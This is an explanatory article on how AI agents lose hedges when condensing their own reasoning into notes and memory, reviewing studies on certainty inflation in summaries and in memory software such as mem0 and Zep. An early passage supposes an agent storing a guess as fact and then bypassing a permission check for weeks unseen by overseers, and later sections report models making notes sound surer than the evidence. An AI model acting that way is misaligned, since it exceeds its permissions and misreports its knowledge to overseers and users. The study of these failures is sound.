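# Loss of hedges when AI agents rewrite tentative reasoning into stored notes

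## How an agent's reasoning becomes a stored note

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program must send it everything it needs each time. The text sent with each call has a maximum length, called the context window. Long tasks outgrow this window, and a task resumed the next day starts with an empty one. Agents therefore write notes, which are condensed accounts of earlier work that the model reads in later calls instead of the full record.

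Much of what an agent stores in its notes is its own unchecked guesses, hypotheses and plans. In the working text, a guess often carries a hedge, which is wording such as "probably", "may" or "not yet checked" that marks a claim as uncertain. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether agents keep these hedges when they condense text into notes, mostly in preprints from 2026. Much of what they measured concerns the words of users or documents rather than an agent's own guesses.

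In a made-up case that will serve as the running example, a coding agent finds that the build, the step that turns source code into a working program, has failed. It suspects the cache, a store of files from earlier builds that can go out of date. It writes, "The build probably fails because of the cache; I have not checked," and moves on to something else. At the end of the session it saves the note "build fails because of the cache". The next day, the agent reads the note in a new session and starts clearing caches. Nobody has tested the cause, but the note is a flat assertion, a claim stated as fact with no hedge and no mark of where it came from.

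AI alignment is the effort to keep AI systems acting as people intend. Losing hedges is a concern in this field because an agent can later act on a passing guess as if it were established. For example, an agent might guess that a permission check was left over from testing and save that guess as a fact. It could then bypass the check for weeks, with no trace of the original doubt visible to it or its overseers.

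### The path from working text to note

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most current coding agents share, using OpenAI's open-source agent Codex as its reference. The program adds the user's message to the agent's state. It then sends the state to the model, appends the response, executes any action the response requests, and appends the result, repeating these steps until the model answers without requesting an action. The part of the state where the model reasons before acting is often called the scratchpad. As long as the state fits in the context window, the model receives the sentence about the cache on every call exactly as the agent wrote it, including the word "probably".

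When the state approaches the limit, the agent performs compaction, replacing its long working history with something shorter. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish selection, which keeps some existing items and discards the rest, from generation, in which a model writes new text. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI generate a summary, while Anthropic's Claude Code first tries lighter measures on large tool outputs. Selection preserves the wording of the messages it keeps whole, but it can still lose hedges. For example, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a mode that clears the model's extended thinking from older turns before removing anything else. If the agent wrote "I have not checked" in its thinking and "it's the cache" in its visible reply, clearing the thinking would remove the hedge without any rewriting.

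The summarising model chooses the wording when it generates the note. *Compaction*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, includes a default prompt for writing down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no instruction on how sure to sound. The only obvious place in that list for a guess about the cache is among the learnings.

Agents often keep the full transcript in storage, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, but they do not work from it because that would be slow and expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary for a single query would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes for the output alone. So the agent carries the summary forward, and the next compaction works on a state that already contains the previous summary.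 Developers can limit this with an option, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, that keeps the most recent turns word for word and summarizes only older ones. Under that option, the cache sentence stays intact for as long as it counts as recent.

Compaction serves a single running task. Memory that outlasts the task starts with a memory write, the step where a model turns recent text into an entry kept for later. Products such as mem0 and LangMem do this by extraction, in which a model reads a conversation and pulls out "facts" that must each make sense on their own. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of mem0 turning "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". Both products dropped the hedge in every one of Kwon's planted cases, though those claims came from users and not from the agent's own reasoning. The format makes hedges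 easy to lose, because a hedge like "I have not checked" makes sense only next to the claim it qualifies. A procedure that cuts text into self-standing statements has to merge the two or leave the hedge out. The alternative is a verbatim store, which keeps the original text and retrieves it unchanged.

Some agents write their own notes directly. Anthropic documents a Claude Code feature in which the agent decides during a session what would be useful in a future one and saves it to files. In April 2026 Anthropic still listed "debugging insights" among the contents, which would cover the cache guess. According to the October 2026 documentation, the agent skips debugging fixes and anything else it can derive from the code. The feature still shows how a note reaches a later reader. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever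 limit comes first. When the index nears its limit, the software reminds the agent to keep one line per entry and move detail into separate files, which the agent opens only when it judges that it needs them. An agent that reads the one-line entry may therefore never see a qualification stored in a detail file.

Consolidation rewrites stored material again, merging earlier experience and entries into lasting knowledge. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes it as the passage from episodic memory (records of particular events) to semantic memory (general statements without the events). For example, three occasions on which a user corrected a date format become "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Du notes that most systems need explicit prompting or simple triggers to consolidate memories, and calls the step fragile and hard to validate.

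Retrieval closes the circle, by bringing stored entries back into the context window when they seem relevant. Du writes the whole cycle as two equations. The agent chooses its action by

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $R(M_t, x_t)$ is what it retrieves from memory $M_t$, and $g_t$ stands for its goals. Memory then changes by

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),$$

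where $U$ covers writing, merging and deleting, $o_t$ is the feedback from the environment and $r_t$ any reward signal. The action $a_t$ appears in both lines. Whatever the note about the cache leads the agent to do will feed the next note.

### Reflections in Generative Agents

Agents have stored inferences alongside observations since at least 2023, when *Generative Agents* described a simulated small town of 25 characters, each run by the model then behind ChatGPT. Each character has a "memory stream", a time-stamped list of plain-language statements. Most are observations, such as "Klaus Mueller is writing a research paper". Two or three times a simulated day, when the importance scores of recent events pass a threshold, the software sends the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant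 to each question and prompts the model for insights, along with the numbers of the supporting records. The resulting insights are stored as "reflections", such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification ...".

The software stores the reflection in the same stream as the observations and the character's plans. The reflection is a guess about character based on a handful of events, but it has the same grammatical form as an observation and carries no hedge. It does keep pointers to the records it cites. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, forming a tree with observations as its leaves and inferences from inferences at its upper levels. To choose which memories to show the model, the software adds up scores for recency, importance and relevance. None of these measures how well the evidence supports a statement, and recency counts from the last time the software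 retrieved the entry, so a reflection that is retrieved often keeps a high recency score.

This did little harm when the aim was believable characters, and it helped, because Du reports that without reflection the characters' behaviour broke down into repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours. The harm appears in tasks that have a right answer. Reflexion, another design from 2023, has an agent write a diagnosis after each failed attempt and read it before the next. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion logs from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent must find and move objects. In 16 of the 50 environments where the agent had needed at least one reflection, its reflections had mostly become near-copies of one another, and none of the 121 reflections in those 16 mentioned the correct object. In one of them the task was to put a cool mug in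 the coffee machine, and all 14 reflections dealt with a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began with the correct task. Dixit and colleagues call this a failure of reality monitoring, a term from psychology for when a person mistakes something they produced themselves for something they observed.

It is less clear how much damage the notes did. With its memory wiped, the agent solved two of the 16 environments on the first attempt, where it had needed seven and eight attempts with its notes. It failed the other 14 either way. The logs come from GPT-3.5, and the confusion of objects disappeared when Dixit and colleagues repeated the test with the newer GPT-4o mini. A recent case suggests that better models have not ended the problem. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes several agents that learn by writing text files, one of which had recorded that it must throw blocks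 to build a tower, when placing them works. Its tallest tower grew significantly after the experimenters erased every mention of that belief. Both cases show a stored inference doing harm, but neither shows the loss of a hedge, since the Reflexion diagnoses were confident from the start.

### What a rewrite can do to a claim

The sentence about the cache may be rewritten several times between being written in the scratchpad and being read the next day. Each rewrite can treat it in one or more of the following ways.

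| What happens | Possible stored wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hedge stays | "Build probably fails because of the cache; I have not checked." | The reader sees the same doubt as the writer |
| The hedge weakens | "Build most likely fails because of the cache." | The note sounds surer, and the missing check is gone |
| The hedge drops out | "I concluded that the build fails because of the cache." | A firm claim, still recognisable as the agent's own |
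| The source drops out | "Build probably fails because of the cache; not checked." | The same doubt, but the claim could be a user's remark or a line from a log |
| The scope widens | "Builds in this project probably fail because of the cache; I have not checked." | One failure has become a rule |
| The claim drops out | No entry | Nothing misleads the reader, and nothing helps |

The example note, "build fails because of the cache", drops both the hedge and the source of the claim. Arguably it also widens the claim's scope, because the present tense covers later build failures too. Software can limit this widening by recording when the agent wrote the note, as Claude Code does for memory files that begin with a structured header.

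A note can keep a hedge and still mislead if it widens the claim. Suppose an agent reasons that the cache probably caused one failed build, then stores a note that the cache probably causes every failed build in the project. The general claim cannot be more probable than the particular one, because it is true only if the particular one is. Using the same "probably" for both overstates the evidence for the general claim, and a check that only looks for missing hedge words would not catch this.

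Leaving the claim out is sometimes the right choice. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) treats admitting a claim to memory as a separate decision, made with confidence thresholds that differ by type of claim, because the same score may mean different things for different types. A strict threshold would keep the cache guess from misleading the next session, but it would also withhold the agent's only idea about the failure.

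### Sounding sure and being right

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose an agent suspects that the cache is breaking a build, and its stored note says "build fails because of the cache." Even if the cache was at fault, the note sounds surer than the agent had reason to be. A reader can judge expressed certainty from the note alone, but has to examine the build to find out whether the claim is true.

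Calibration is a property of a set of claims rather than of a single claim. A well-calibrated agent is right about 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. If it marks its hunches about failed builds "probably" and seven in ten turn out correct, the word is accurate. Notes that state the same hunches without "probably" would sound certain but be wrong three times in ten.

A rewrite that adds no evidence should leave the expressed certainty of a claim unchanged. If it makes the claim sound surer than the source did, the result is certainty inflation. The confidence an agent is entitled to have in a hypothesis $h$ is $\Pr(h \mid \eta)$, where $\eta$ is everything the agent has done and observed. Summarising doesn't change $\eta$, so $\Pr(h \mid \eta)$ stays the same. Adding doubt is also an error, because a summary that reports a tested result as "may be the cause" leaves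 out what the agent learned by testing.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formal picture to describe what ordinary memory software discards. Suppose the agent's evidence about the failed build gives a probability of 0.6 to the cache, 0.3 to a changed dependency and 0.1 to a network fault (figures invented for illustration). A typical store records only the most probable cause, so it keeps "cache" and drops the probabilities. A later reader cannot tell from the note whether the cache's probability was 0.6 or 0.99, and only new evidence can recover the difference.

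Such evidence may be slow to arrive. In an example from Liao and colleagues, an agent meets repeated timeouts from an online service, stores "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on, so it never makes the request that would have shown that the trouble was temporary. They call this self-reinforcing error. The cache note could also reinforce itself. If the agent clears the cache and the network fault happens to pass, the build will succeed and the agent may save "clearing the cache fixes the build". That note rests on an observation, but one that cannot show whether the build succeeded because the cache was cleared or because the network recovered.

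A stored note should keep the hedges in the agent's reasoning, even though those hedges may be badly calibrated. If a model writes "probably" about things it gets right 95 per cent of the time, firmer notes would serve it better. But the summariser can't tell this from the sentence it is rewriting, and making every note firmer would also make the bad guesses firmer. Having later sessions distrust every note equally doesn't help much either, because they would then treat a cause the agent confirmed with three tests the same as a hunch. This standard is also practical, because researchers can apply it by comparing the note with the reasoning, without first finding out whether the agent's diagnosis was correct.

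A summary can faithfully preserve an agent's guess even when the guess was unsupported. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) isolates this problem by having a model write a lasting lesson from a run whose outcome depended only on chance. Any cause named in that lesson lacks support before the lesson is rewritten.

Merging entries needs more care, because combining notes may legitimately increase certainty. Three separate corrections of a date format are better evidence of a preference than one. Similarly, three notes about the cache justify a firmer combined note if each records a failure that the agent traced by experiment. If all three come from the same unchecked remark, they are one guess written down three times, and treating them as independent evidence inflates the claim. The consolidating model needs to know where each entry came from to tell these cases apart, so losing the source is a problem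 even when the hedge survives.

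## Experiments on summaries and paraphrases of published text

The effect of rewriting on hedges is easiest to measure in published text, because the source wording is fixed and researchers can compare how sure the source and the rewrite sound. The first large experiments used scientific abstracts, single research findings and chest X-ray reports. These experiments isolate the effect of a single rewrite, but they provide limited evidence about an agent's own guesses because the sources are other people's finished sentences.

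### Broader claims in science summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

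Two coders judged whether each text drew a restricted or a generalised conclusion. A restricted conclusion describes, in the past tense, what happened to the people studied. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it used the present tense, recommended an action, or was a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category with no quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"). One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide were superior to placebo over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

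Peters and Chin-Yee calculate a model's overgeneralisation rate by subtracting the share of abstracts that already contained a generalised conclusion from the share of summaries that did. For LLaMA 3.3, 89 of 100 summaries contained one, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, so the reported rate is 69 per cent. By this measure the three worst models, LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries rarely narrowed a conclusion. With a plain request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts out of 100 and narrowed three. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

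Medical experts had summarised the same 100 full articles for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, which provided a human baseline. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did, with an odds ratio of 4.85 against the expert versions. If the experts had generalised in 30 per cent of their summaries, that ratio would put the models at about 68 per cent, a little over twice as often. *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison because specialists write it for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

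When prompted not to introduce any inaccuracies, the models had 1.90 times the odds of producing a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26 to 67 per cent, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people trying not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the models did not treat a broader claim as an inaccuracy, because the instruction mentioned neither scope nor certainty.

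This evidence is indirect for lost hedges, because the coding measures how widely a claim applies more than how surely the text states it. The broadened claims often still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". For example, "Builds in this project probably fail because of the cache" would count as an overgeneralisation even though it keeps its hedge. A summary that turned "the drug may have helped these patients" into "the drug helped these patients" would not count, because both versions are in the past tense and concern only the people studied. The models are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025.

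In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers take broad claims to be certain. They showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each as a bare generic, in the past tense or with a hedge, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 runs each. Overall, the generics seemed to apply more widely than the past-tense versions but were slightly less credible, so a rewrite can broaden a claim without making it more convincing. Laypeople rated generics as broader and more credible than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and both models rated them higher still on both measures.

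The researchers also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the humans, 64 per cent preferred "this study suggests" and 6 per cent the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52 per cent of the time, and one of its answers included the claim that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the humans'. A model that prefers firm wording in a survey may still copy a hedge when it summarises.

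### Measuring how sure a text sounds

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured expressed certainty itself. Suppose $c(x)$ is how sure a text $x$ sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's rewrite $x_M$ of an original $x_o$ then changes the certainty by

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

A positive $\delta$ is certainty inflation, and a negative $\delta$ is deflation. Belem and colleagues call the share of rewrites with a nonzero $\delta$ "certainty distortion".

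It is hard to measure $c$ directly from a text. Earlier classifiers scored each text separately and gave nearly every confident sentence a score near the maximum. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of the liver in a disease, and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore estimate $\delta$ by comparing the two texts directly. GPT-5.4 mini reads both without being told which is the original, reasons about the wording of each, and picks one of five verdicts between "Clearly A" and "Clearly B". It judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it favours a different text each time, the pair counts as unchanged.

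To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the same pairs. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated better with the average human rating than a typical annotator's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. These results are decent support for the judge's averages over hundreds of rewrites but poor support for its verdict on any single sentence, since people often disagree about whether a sentence has become more certain.

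In 100 pairs that Belem and colleagues had constructed to sound equally certain, the judge, using an early version of its prompt, wrongly detected a rise in certainty in nine and a fall in four. It correctly detected 91 of 100 deliberate rises and 99 of 100 deliberate falls. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the false positives were too rare to explain the distortion that the study later found in scientific text.

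### One rewrite of one sentence

Five models rewrote 397 one-sentence research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues selected half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it for a patient. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source. The last two give the number of rewrites that sounded more certain for each one that sounded less certain.

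| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Rises per fall, findings | Rises per fall, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
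| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Even when asked only to paraphrase, models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 per cent of the research findings. Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both research findings and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often in research findings, but in X-ray sentences it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B was also balanced on findings, but it more often lowered certainty in X-ray sentences.

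One of the X-ray examples resembles the cache note. The original sentence gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation, among others, for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the enlarged space to the disease. A clinician reading the paraphrase might then treat the patient for a disease that was only a tentative diagnosis.

Unchecked guesses are usually hedged, so the figures for hedged sources matter most here. Belem and colleagues ranked the research findings by how certain they sounded. In the least certain quarter, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the sentences. In the most certain quarter, the models lowered the certainty of 20 to 50 per cent. The two groups were the same size and sat at opposite ends of the scale, so unequal room to move does not seem to explain the difference. The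 models raised the certainty of hedged X-ray sentences less often, in 25 to 30 per cent of cases.

Many of these shifts are slight. If only the verdicts "Clearly original" and "Clearly modified" count, distortion in news rewriting falls from 44.3–75.3 per cent to 4.3–15.6 per cent. Even then, four of the five models inflated more than they deflated, by ratios of 1.4 to 1.8. How common the problem is therefore depends on how small a change matters. Replacing "suggests" with "shows" may do little harm in a news story, but in an agent's notes it could lead the agent to skip a test.

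### Larger and newer models

Several of the five models are small, so Belem and colleagues repeated the news rewriting and the X-ray paraphrasing with larger models from the same families. In the Claude family, the share of news claims distorted fell from 74.8 per cent with Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 per cent with Opus 4.7. Nearly all of the drop was in inflated claims, which fell from 49.6 to 31.7 per cent, while the share of deflated claims hardly changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash still distorted 69.5 per cent. The full GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1 per cent, slightly more than its smallest version, but it made claims sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain. On X-ray paraphrases, however, most of its distortions made claims sound more certain. Larger models can therefore still lose hedges, and the direction of the error can depend on the task.

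OpenAI's later models can add far more doubt than this. In Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, twelve models rewrote 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, with the instruction to make each one hold up under peer review. A second model tracked each claim through the rewrite. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 per cent of the original claims and explicitly retracted 7.9 per cent, compared with 12 and 0.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. From GPT-5.5 onwards, OpenAI's models also inserted clearly more qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported than the original text contained. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, while most of the added qualifications were redundant.

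That behaviour depended on the request. None of the twelve models added unsupported qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing. When the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added them at about 80 per cent of its rate under peer review. An agent that writes notes usually gets an instruction closer to polishing, such as Anthropic's default compaction prompt, which does not ask the model to check anything. The caution that newer models show under review may therefore never appear in their notes. The main measures that Liao, Huang and colleagues use also cover only added doubt, not how often the same models made a claim firmer.

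### Whole documents

An agent condensing its history works on pages of text and may merge or drop claims. Belem and colleagues' closest test to this used 500 academic abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The models paraphrased both, summarised each abstract in one sentence and simplified each report for a patient. The judge first matched each claim in the source to its counterpart in the output, then compared how certain the two sounded.

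Distortion was rarer than in single sentences, affecting 15 to 25 per cent of matched claims from abstracts and 2 to 5 per cent of matched sentences from X-ray reports. It was also more lopsided. In abstracts there were 3.1 to 11.3 rises in certainty for every fall, depending on the model, and in X-ray reports there were 0.9 to 4.6. Nobody has validated this version of the judge against human readers, and Belem and colleagues call the results initial evidence.

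### The disagreement over temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries at temperature 0 had 76 per cent lower odds of a generalised conclusion than summaries at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting when accuracy matters. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9 to 20 per cent across their models compared with sampling at temperature 1, and that most of the additional changes made claims sound surer.

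The two results can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Peters and Chin-Yee would count a summary as faithful if it stayed in the past tense and kept its quantities, even if it replaced "may have" with "did". The studies also differed in model generation, comparison temperatures and text length, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. One possible explanation for the rise in certainty is that the most probable phrasing of a claim tends to be firm, while sampling sometimes produces a hedged one. The measurements of certainty are more relevant to notes about unchecked guesses, so a developer has no good reason to expect a low temperature to preserve hedges.

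### Sources that already sound too sure

All of these comparisons treat the source as the standard, but a source that is itself condensed may already have lost some of the doubt. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly each of thousands of articles states its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion made the weakest claim in six of the eight journals. In the other two, which covered the humanities and the social sciences, the sections were similar. A model that reads only the abstract would therefore start from a firmer version of the finding than the one in the discussion, and even a perfectly faithful summary would keep the firmer wording.

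Thelwall's evidence comes from one publisher and one model. He deliberately left out a human check because he wanted to know how a language model would interpret the wording. An agent could run into the same problem whenever it summarises a progress report instead of the working behind it.

Published research may also be losing hedges. *SciZoom (2026)* compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use, and found that hedging words were 22.8 per cent less frequent in the later ones (1.45 per thousand words, down from 1.88). Assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level. The pattern is consistent with models removing hedges from drafts, but it could also come from changes in what researchers write about or how they like to write. Thelwall cites an earlier study that found a decline in hedging words in the journal *Science* between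 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### Why rewrites sound surer

Hedges take up words, so a shorter text has less room for them. In a regression by Belem and colleagues, shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty, but news rewriting still had a separate effect after they controlled for length and similarity of meaning. Even among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models inflated certainty in about 45 to 55 per cent of the news versions. Shortening is therefore part of the cause, and it could be a larger part for agents than in these tests, because a compaction can reduce hundreds of thousands of tokens to a small fraction of that.

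Genre conventions explain some of the remaining distortion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote as journalists, they used openings such as "Scientists have discovered", which present a result as an established fact. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases such as "We find" and distorted less. Human journalists have the same habit, but the judge found changed certainty in only 23.9 per cent of the human-written news versions of these findings, about half the rate of the best model. The comparison is loose, because the journalists had more context and different aims. Journalistic style also cannot explain the distortion in plain paraphrases. X-ray reports have established conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and models that learned those conventions in training might preserve more of that doubt. The genre of the note itself could also matter. Memory entries and lists of "learnings"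 tend to consist of short declarative statements, and none of these studies tested whether that format alone makes a model express more certainty.

A third explanation for inflation is training that rewards decisive answers. Developers adjust models using human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and raters may prefer answers that sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2024) on question answering, in which a preference for certainty-strengthening words emerged after this training and the reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. ChatGPT-5's reasons for choosing the bare generic are consistent with this explanation. But question answering is a different task from rewriting, and neither Belem and colleagues nor Peters and Chin-Yee ran the decisive experiment, which would compare the same model's rewrites before and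 after this training. The qualifications that OpenAI's newer models added also show that whatever causes inflation does not operate under every instruction.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models firm up claims they already believe and soften those they doubt. They asked the models about each research finding, combined the direction and strength of the answer into a single score, and compared that score with how the model had changed the sentence. They found no meaningful correlation (a Kendall rank correlation of about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), so prior belief alone does not explain the shifts in ordinary scientific findings. It may still matter for contested claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness (2026)*, which attributes departures from the source to alignment training, has models summarise documents whose central claim may be false or controversial, and its grading rubric includes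 a label for claims that the summary has weakened.

### When the model rewrites its own guess

None of these experiments had a model rewrite its own reasoning, so hedges could be lost more or less often in agents' notes than in these tests. The single-sentence tests put the hedge next to the claim, so the model had to process the word "may" to paraphrase the finding. In the cache example, "I have not checked" is a separate clause. In a long session, the agent might express its doubt several steps before or after the diagnosis, and a summariser could copy the diagnosis word for word while leaving out the doubt.

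Distortion was much lower for X-ray sentences than for research findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that this is because a model knows nothing in advance about a particular patient, so it has fewer familiar phrasings to fall back on. An agent's guess about why one build failed on one day is similarly specific, so it might also be distorted less. This advantage would weaken if the note stated a general rule instead, because statements such as "stale caches break builds" are common in the text that models learn from.

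The test of prior belief also applies poorly to agents' notes. It used findings that other people had published, about which a model might hold no strong view. An agent's diagnosis of a failed build is the model's own output, and the same model often summarises it. These experiments did not test whether a model trusts its own earlier statements more than someone else's.

Belem and colleagues could treat every rise in certainty as an error because the model had only the sentence to go on. A summariser that reads an agent's full transcript may find that a later test confirmed the agent's suspicion about the cache, in which case a firmer note is correct. Measuring certainty inflation in agents' notes therefore requires comparing each note with everything the agent had done by the time it was written, including the checks that failed.

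## Tests of memory software that rewrites conversations

Software such as mem0 and LangMem turns conversations into entries that an agent later reads as facts, so tests of it are more relevant to agent memory than the experiments on abstracts and X-ray reports. Four preprints from 2026 examined how this rewriting affects a claim's hedge or source. They report failure rates from zero to 100 per cent, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted.

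### How fact extraction works

The extracting model receives the recent messages and instructions about what to remember. In the mem0 installation that Kwon tested, the software then converts each statement the model returns into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Later it retrieves the statements whose embeddings are closest to that of a new request. The agent receives these statements without the conversation they came from.

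The instructions differ a good deal between products. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, adapted the prompts of several memory systems to a common format. Their "classic" mem0 prompt gives the model the role of organising personal information, such as preferences and plans, and excludes anything irrelevant to the user's future interactions. Their "additive" mem0 prompt also covers the assistant's solutions and recommendations, and includes an instruction to keep qualifiers. The LangMem prompt goes further and includes an instruction to caveat uncertain or hypothetical information. The prompt for Graphiti, the software behind the memory service Zep, instead forbids appending "reasoning or confidence commentary". It also requires each fact to stand alone, because the conversation will be gone at retrieval.

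A model following the classic mem0 prompt might skip the guess about the cache, because it concerns the build and not the user. The additive and LangMem prompts would each give the model a reason to store the guess and keep "probably". Under the Graphiti prompt, the model could treat "I have not checked" as commentary and store only "The build fails because of the cache".

Every prompt in the comparison ends with a request for concise declarative sentences, each labelled as a fact, preference, intention, rule or "other". This shared format also adds some pressure to drop hedges, because no label fits a guess and a short hedge such as "probably" fits in a concise sentence more easily than a longer one such as "I have not checked".

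Developers also have little reason to notice the loss. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) observes that they tune memory compression for task accuracy, speed and token count. An entry that keeps the answer but drops who gave it and how sure they were does well on all three. It would also pass checks for factual accuracy, because the claim is unchanged.

### One remark in three stores

In the paper that introduced the example of Alice's clearance, Kwon gave the same kind of remark to mem0, LangMem and a verbatim store that searches the original messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the extraction for mem0 and LangMem. Each system had ten trials. Mem0 and LangMem stored the claim as a bare fact in all of them, and the verbatim store never did.

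The remark's wording expresses no doubt, although Kwon describes it as hedged. It opens as a "quick note for the records" and continues, "Alice was promoted to admin last week, so her clearance is admin now." The products removed the sign that a user had said this in passing. Kwon's score measures the same loss, because an entry failed if it asserted that Alice was an admin and contained no word pointing to a source, such as "said", "noted" or "user:". The verbatim store puts the speaker's label in front of every message, so its failure score could only be zero. The result is good evidence that both products discard the source of a remark, but weak evidence about hedges.

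Two of the follow-up tests can't show whether the software drops hedges, because none of the five wordings Kwon used for the claim expressed uncertainty. In the first test, both products stored a bare fact for every wording. One wording mentioned that Alice "made admin last Friday" between a remark about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye, and mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". In the second test, Kwon tried four different models behind mem0 and counted the entries that expressed no uncertainty. With each model, four or five of the five entries expressed none, but a faithful entry would have been counted too.

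A smaller test did use real hedges. Zep stores facts as links in a graph and reconciles new facts with old ones. Kwon gave it claims about twelve people in three forms:

- When the message was that someone was "probably an admin", Zep stored a flat fact for none of the twelve. The count would be the same whether Zep kept the "probably" or left the claim out.
- When the message began "rumor has it", Zep stored a flat statement of the promotion for eleven of the twelve.
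- When the message attributed the claim to somebody, Zep stored it without the attribution for all twelve.

Zep kept the original message alongside the unhedged fact, but the agent could still retrieve the unhedged version. If the pattern held for other products, it would be mildly encouraging for agents' own guesses, which tend to be hedged with words such as "probably" more often than marked as hearsay. For mem0, the only comparable figure comes from Kwon's *FACTWASH*, in which an automatic checker flagged five of eight entries that mem0 had made from hedged hearsay. About a quarter of the checker's flags on real output are false alarms, and it also misses some lost hedges, so the true number could be higher or lower.

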